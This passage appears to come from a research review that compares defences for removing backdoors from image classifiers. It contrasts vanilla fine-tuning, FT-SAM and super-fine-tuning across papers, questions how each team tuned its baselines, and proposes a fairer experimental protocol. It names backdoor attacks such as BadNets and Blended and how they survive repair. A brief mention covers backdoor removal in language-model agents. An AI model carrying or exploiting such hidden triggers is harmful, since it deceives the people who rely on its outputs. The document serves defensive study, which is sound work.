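| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.001 or 0.0001 | cycles between 0.0003 and 0.1 |
| Clean images | 2,500 (5%) | 50,000 (100%) | 50,000 (100%) |
| Epochs | 100 | 100 | 3 to 14 |
| Steps | about 1,000 | about 19,600 | about 600 to 2,800 |
| ASR before | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
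| ASR after | 82.2% | 97.8% | 8.2% |
| Clean accuracy after | 92.5% | shown only as a curve | 93.7% |

The number of epochs in the last column is uncertain. Sha and colleagues report that this result took 0.089 GPU hours, which they elsewhere equate with three epochs, but their conventional fine-tuning would run for about 14 epochs in that time.

Both papers describe their ordinary baseline as fine-tuning at the learning rate originally used to train the backdoored network. That rate was 0.01 in one paper and 0.001 or 0.0001 in the other.

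The amount of clean data does not seem to explain most of the gap between 82.2% and 8.2%. Sha and colleagues used 20 times as much as Zhu and colleagues, but their conventional run used the same 50,000 images as the run that reached 8.2%, and it hardly weakened the backdoor. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the ASR was 88.0% with 500 images, 82.2% with 2,500 and 77.2% with 5,000, a drop of only about 11 points for ten times as much data and ten times as many steps.

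The learning rate explains more of the disagreement. As a rough measure of how much training each network received, the next table gives the run's average learning rate multiplied by its number of steps, assuming a batch size of 256 throughout.

| Run | Clean images | Highest rate | Average rate × steps | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, vanilla | 2,500 | 0.01 | 10 | 82.2% |
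| Sha and colleagues, super-fine-tuning | 5,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 95.4% |
| Sha and colleagues, conventional | 50,000 | 0.001 | 20 | 97.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues, vanilla | 5,000 | 0.01 | 20 | 77.2% |
| Sha and colleagues, super-fine-tuning | 10,000 | 0.1 | 20 | 4.4% |
| Sha and colleagues, super-fine-tuning | 50,000 | 0.1 | at least 29 | 8.2% |

In the three runs with a product of about 20, the ASR falls as the highest rate goes up, which suggests that large steps have an effect that many small ones don't. (If the conventional run really used a rate of 0.0001, its product is only 2 and it doesn't belong in this comparison.) At a product of 10, however, the run with the higher rate left the stronger backdoor.

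Super-fine-tuning compared worst in the two runs with 5,000 images. It left an ASR of 95.4% and a clean accuracy of 91.9%, while ordinary fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 left 77.2% and 92.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning was slightly better on both measures, though neither result is useful to a defender. The large advantage that Sha and colleagues report therefore depends on having at least 10,000 clean images and on a baseline learning rate no more than a tenth of the one Zhu and colleagues used.

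The backdoored networks may also differ. A lower learning rate during training allows a network to settle in a sharper minimum, so Sha and colleagues may have started from sharper minima, though nobody has measured this. Architecture also affects the result. When Zhu and colleagues repeated their test on a VGG19 network with the same learning rate and share of clean data, vanilla fine-tuning lowered the Blended attack's ASR to 56.2%, 26 points below the ResNet result.

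Chance could explain some of the remaining disagreement. If single runs can vary as erratically as Zhu and colleagues' results for the Trojan backdoor, 82.2% isn't a reliable estimate of what fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 does to a Blended backdoor.

### Two papers in which vanilla fine-tuning works

Other teams, Min and colleagues among them, found that vanilla fine-tuning does remove this backdoor at a poisoning rate of 10%.

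Measurements by Karim and colleagues (2024) suggest that vanilla fine-tuning can remove strong attacks such as Blended, although their introduction says it cannot. They report a label correction rate, the share of triggered images that the repaired network assigns to their true class. These images can't count as successful attacks, so the attack success rate (ASR) is at most 100% minus the label correction rate.

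| Method | Label correction, Blended | Mean over 12 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla fine-tuning | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| FT-SAM | 84.5% | 78.2% |
| FIP | 85.6% | 79.4% |

The ASR of the Blended backdoor after vanilla fine-tuning can therefore be at most 18.6%. Zhu and colleagues measured 88.0% after fine-tuning on 500 clean images, with the same architecture, dataset and poisoning rate. The difference between vanilla fine-tuning and FT-SAM is very large in their results but almost disappears here.

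An earlier paper by largely the same team as Karim and colleagues gives an ASR of 4.77% for this case. That figure is one of those whose decimals match the results of an unrelated pruning method, so it is safer to rely on the ceiling of 18.6%. Even the ceiling is hard to reconcile with 88.0%. The most useful replication would be to run both teams' fine-tuning code on each team's saved network. This would show whether the disagreement comes from a training setting in the code or from the way the backdoor was planted in the network.

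### What FT-SAM costs in accuracy

Published results also differ on how FT-SAM affects clean accuracy. In Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, the average rose from 91.24% to 92.10%. When Karim and colleagues ran FT-SAM, clean accuracy fell by an average of 4.53 points across 14 attacks.

The rise comes from two networks that started with unusually low accuracy. In Zhu and colleagues' results at a poisoning rate of 5%, where all ten networks started above 91%, FT-SAM lowered average accuracy from 93.04% to 92.65%. At 1%, the average fell from 93.24% to 92.64%. A loss of about half a point is therefore a fairer summary of their results with 2,500 clean images.

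Karim and colleagues apparently used only 500 images. Zhu and colleagues also ran FT-SAM with 500, so the effect of having less data can be separated out. The table gives the change in clean accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the attacks that both papers tested.

| Attack | Zhu and colleagues, 2,500 images | Zhu and colleagues, 500 images | Karim and colleagues, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
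| BadNets | +0.4 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Blended | −1.0 | −2.6 | −5.2 |
| Input-aware | −0.3 | −0.9 | −4.1 |
| Trojan | −0.7 | −2.8 | −3.1 |
| WaNet | +0.1 | −2.0 | −4.8 |
| **Mean** | **−0.3** | **−2.2** | **−4.8** |

Having less data accounts for 1.9 of the 4.5 points between the first and last columns. The remaining 2.6 points could come from a different learning rate, number of epochs or perturbation radius ρ. Zhu and colleagues point out that a smaller ρ preserves accuracy when clean images are scarce but weakens removal. However, they kept ρ at 2 for every data size they tested.

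Karim and colleagues also applied FT-SAM to a network without a backdoor, and its accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, from 95.21% to 93.80%. Most of the accuracy lost in their rerun is therefore specific to backdoored networks rather than a general effect of training on 500 images. With fewer images, accuracy fell much further. Their BadNets network dropped from 92.96% to 84.52% with 250 clean images, 83.63% with 50 and 74.10% with ten.

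In their comparison of data sizes, the result for adversarial neuron pruning with 500 images (an ASR of 2.84% and an accuracy of 85.96%) is identical to the result for I-BAU, a different defence, in their main comparison. At least one of these entries must be mislabelled, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the reruns of other teams' methods.

Dunnett and colleagues proposed none of the methods they tested, so they had less stake in the results. Across their benchmark, FT-SAM removed backdoors better than vanilla fine-tuning but had a higher median loss of accuracy, and the loss grew as clean images became scarcer. FT-SAM therefore does seem to reduce accuracy somewhat, which a defender with a few hundred CIFAR-10 images will probably notice but one with a few thousand may hardly notice.

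### How carefully each team tuned its baselines

A new method looks better if its inventors tune it and leave the competing methods at their default settings. For FT-SAM, Zhu and colleagues set ρ to 2 for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, to 8 for the same network on two other datasets, and to 6 for VGG19. At lower poisoning rates, they often got better results by adjusting ρ between 2 and 10. They always ran vanilla fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.01.

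The paper adjusted one competing method, adversarial neuron pruning, doubling its threshold from the recommended 0.2 to 0.4 because the lower value failed to remove backdoors. It did not make the equivalent adjustment to vanilla fine-tuning, which would have been to raise the learning rate.

Their vanilla results at low poisoning rates also appear to contain a copying error. For all ten attacks, the accuracy and ASR after vanilla fine-tuning are the same to the last digit at a poisoning rate of 1% as at 5%, although the networks differed before fine-tuning. At 1%, the Blended ASR reportedly rose from 73.88% to 83.63% after training on clean images, and four other attacks show similar rises. The 1% figures are therefore not reliable evidence that vanilla fine-tuning fails on lightly poisoned networks. The results at 10% don't have this problem.

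Zhu and colleagues' experiment with a weight penalty shows how much a little tuning can matter. These are the results for Blended:

| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla fine-tuning | 92.48% | 82.22% |
| Weight penalty, γ = 0.001 | 92.77% | 74.13% |
| Weight penalty, γ = 0.005 | 91.80% | 7.73% |
| Weight penalty, γ = 0.01 | 89.13% | 1.24% |
| FT-SAM | 92.44% | 4.91% |

FT-SAM lowers the ASR by 77 points more than the untuned baseline does, with no loss of accuracy. When the baseline uses a well-chosen penalty, FT-SAM's advantage shrinks to about three points of ASR and 0.6 points of accuracy, although the best penalty varies between attacks. Tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap further, but Zhu and colleagues don't report a learning-rate sweep for vanilla fine-tuning.

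Sha and colleagues used a low learning rate for the conventional baseline in their main comparison, although they had found in their own tests that a rate of 0.1 works much faster. The comparison doesn't include a plain run that starts at 0.1 and decays to zero, so it is unclear whether the cycles in super-fine-tuning contribute anything beyond a high rate followed by a low one.

Benchmarks reduce this sort of favouritism but don't eliminate the problem. Experiments that use BackdoorBench can still use different learning rates, as the two Blended experiments did. Dunnett and colleagues ran 16 methods against eight attacks, on three datasets and four architectures, in 122,236 experiments. They used BackdoorBench's default settings for the methods it already included, such as vanilla fine-tuning, and the inventors' published settings for the rest. No method got special treatment, but testing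 each in only one configuration doesn't show how well it would do at its best learning rate.

Vanilla fine-tuning still did well. Only two of the newer fine-tuning methods, FT-SAM and SAU, reduced the ASR more reliably. SAU trains the network to resist input changes that fool both it and the original backdoored network in the same way. Feature Shift Tuning, I-BAU and several others did not beat vanilla fine-tuning overall. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that progress since 2018 has been smaller than most papers claim.

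When the number of epochs is fixed, a larger clean dataset can also mean more training steps, so a method that appears to need more data may only need more steps. Dunnett and colleagues gave the defender 2, 10 or 100 images per class, which on CIFAR-10 means 20, 100 or 1,000 images. With batches of 256, a hundred epochs would take 100 steps for either of the smaller sets and 400 for the largest.

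### Choosing a rate without the trigger

Researchers planted the backdoor and know its trigger, so they can measure the ASR at each learning rate and choose the best one. Dunnett and colleagues point out that a defender, who doesn't know the trigger, can therefore tune settings only to protect clean accuracy, and that holding back images to measure accuracy leaves fewer for the repair.

Clean accuracy alone is a bad guide to whether fine-tuning has removed a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues' Blended network had an accuracy of 92.48% after vanilla fine-tuning and 92.44% after FT-SAM, a difference of four images in 10,000, but its ASR was 82.22% with vanilla fine-tuning and 4.91% with FT-SAM. A defender who held back 500 images would measure each accuracy with a standard error of about 1.2 points, and so could not detect a difference that small. Low learning rates change the network least, so picking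 the most accurate network also tends to favour the lowest rate, which is the most likely to leave the backdoor intact.

A defender can make better use of clean accuracy by deciding in advance how much of it to give up, say two points, and using the highest learning rate that stays within that limit. Min and colleagues suggest choosing the radius in path-aware minimization in much the same way. But no fixed limit guarantees that the backdoor will be removed. With 5,000 clean images, Sha and colleagues had to accept an accuracy of 88.1% to remove the Blended backdoor. A defender who required at least 90% would have stopped at the lower peak learning rate, which gave 91.9% accuracy but left a backdoor that still worked 95% of the time.

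The defender can also train a different backdoor with a known trigger into each of several copies of the suspect network, then look for a learning rate that removes all of them within the accuracy budget. Several kinds of trigger are necessary, because a rate that removes a BadNets patch can leave a Blended backdoor almost untouched. A backdoor added late may also be easier to remove than one learned during the original training, so the chosen rate is more likely to be too low than too high, and a somewhat higher rate would be sensible if the budget allows. This procedure has had little testing on image classifiers, though Huang and colleagues used a second, known backdoor to help remove the first from their language-model agents.

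Reconstructing the attacker's trigger from the network would be more direct, since the defender could then estimate the ASR, but reconstruction is unreliable. Most methods search for a small change to the image that causes the wrong answer, and have to choose in advance how to measure the size of the change. Limiting the sum of the absolute pixel changes should suit a patch, and limiting the sum of their squares should suit a faint pattern over the whole image. Dunnett and colleagues found that neither choice worked consistently better against the triggers it should suit. Many small changes also cause wrong answers in networks without a backdoor, and the search can find one of those instead of the trigger.

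Even the same reconstruction method can succeed in one paper and fail in another. Sha and colleagues list Neural Cleanse as the only other defence that worked against Blended on CIFAR-10, while in Zhu and colleagues' experiments it left the ASR at 84.3%. A low ASR on a reconstructed trigger is therefore weak evidence that the real trigger has stopped working, though a high ASR is more informative because it shows that some pattern still controls the network's answers.

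### A fairer comparison

Many papers reduce the trade-off between ASR and accuracy to one number. Zhu and colleagues use a defence effectiveness rating,

DER = (max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1) / 2

where ΔASR and ΔACC are the drops in ASR and clean accuracy, as fractions. A method that cuts the ASR from 100% to 0% and loses ten points of accuracy has a rating of 0.95. So does a method that loses no accuracy and leaves the ASR at 10%. Few defenders would be indifferent between the two. The scale is also easy to misread, since doing nothing gives 0.5, and vanilla fine-tuning has a rating of 0.57 for the Blended backdoor it barely touched.

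A plot of ASR against clean accuracy, with a curve for each method and a point for each learning rate, avoids both problems. If vanilla fine-tuning reaches 92.4% accuracy and a 5% ASR at some learning rate, FT-SAM's benefit on Blended is mainly that it works at a learning rate of 0.01. If no learning rate achieves both, the perturbation in FT-SAM has an effect that larger steps can't reproduce.

To produce such curves for image classifiers, an experiment could proceed as follows:

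1. Train backdoored networks with at least BadNets, Blended and one clean-label attack, at poisoning rates of 1% and 10%, and publish the weights. Include a benign network, to measure what each repair costs when there is nothing to remove.
2. Give every method the same clean images and the same number of gradient computations, so that 1,000 ordinary steps correspond to 500 SAM steps.
3. Run every method at learning rates of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, and let the rate fall to zero by the end of each run. If one method has another setting to tune, such as ρ, give the others an equal number of extra trials.
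4. Repeat each run with at least five random seeds and different draws of clean images, and show every result as well as the averages.
5. Mark on each curve the point that a defender would have chosen without the trigger, using a rule fixed beforehand, such as the highest rate that costs no more than two points of accuracy.
6. Record how many triggered images the repaired network classifies correctly. Dunnett and colleagues found that many methods lower the ASR without restoring the right answers.
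7. Retrain the chosen networks on a few poisoned images, next to a network that never had a backdoor, to see whether the backdoor returns unusually fast.

The sweep takes 720 runs with four methods and the six backdoored networks in the first step, not counting any extra trials for settings such as ρ. That is under 1% of the number of experiments in Dunnett and colleagues' benchmark.
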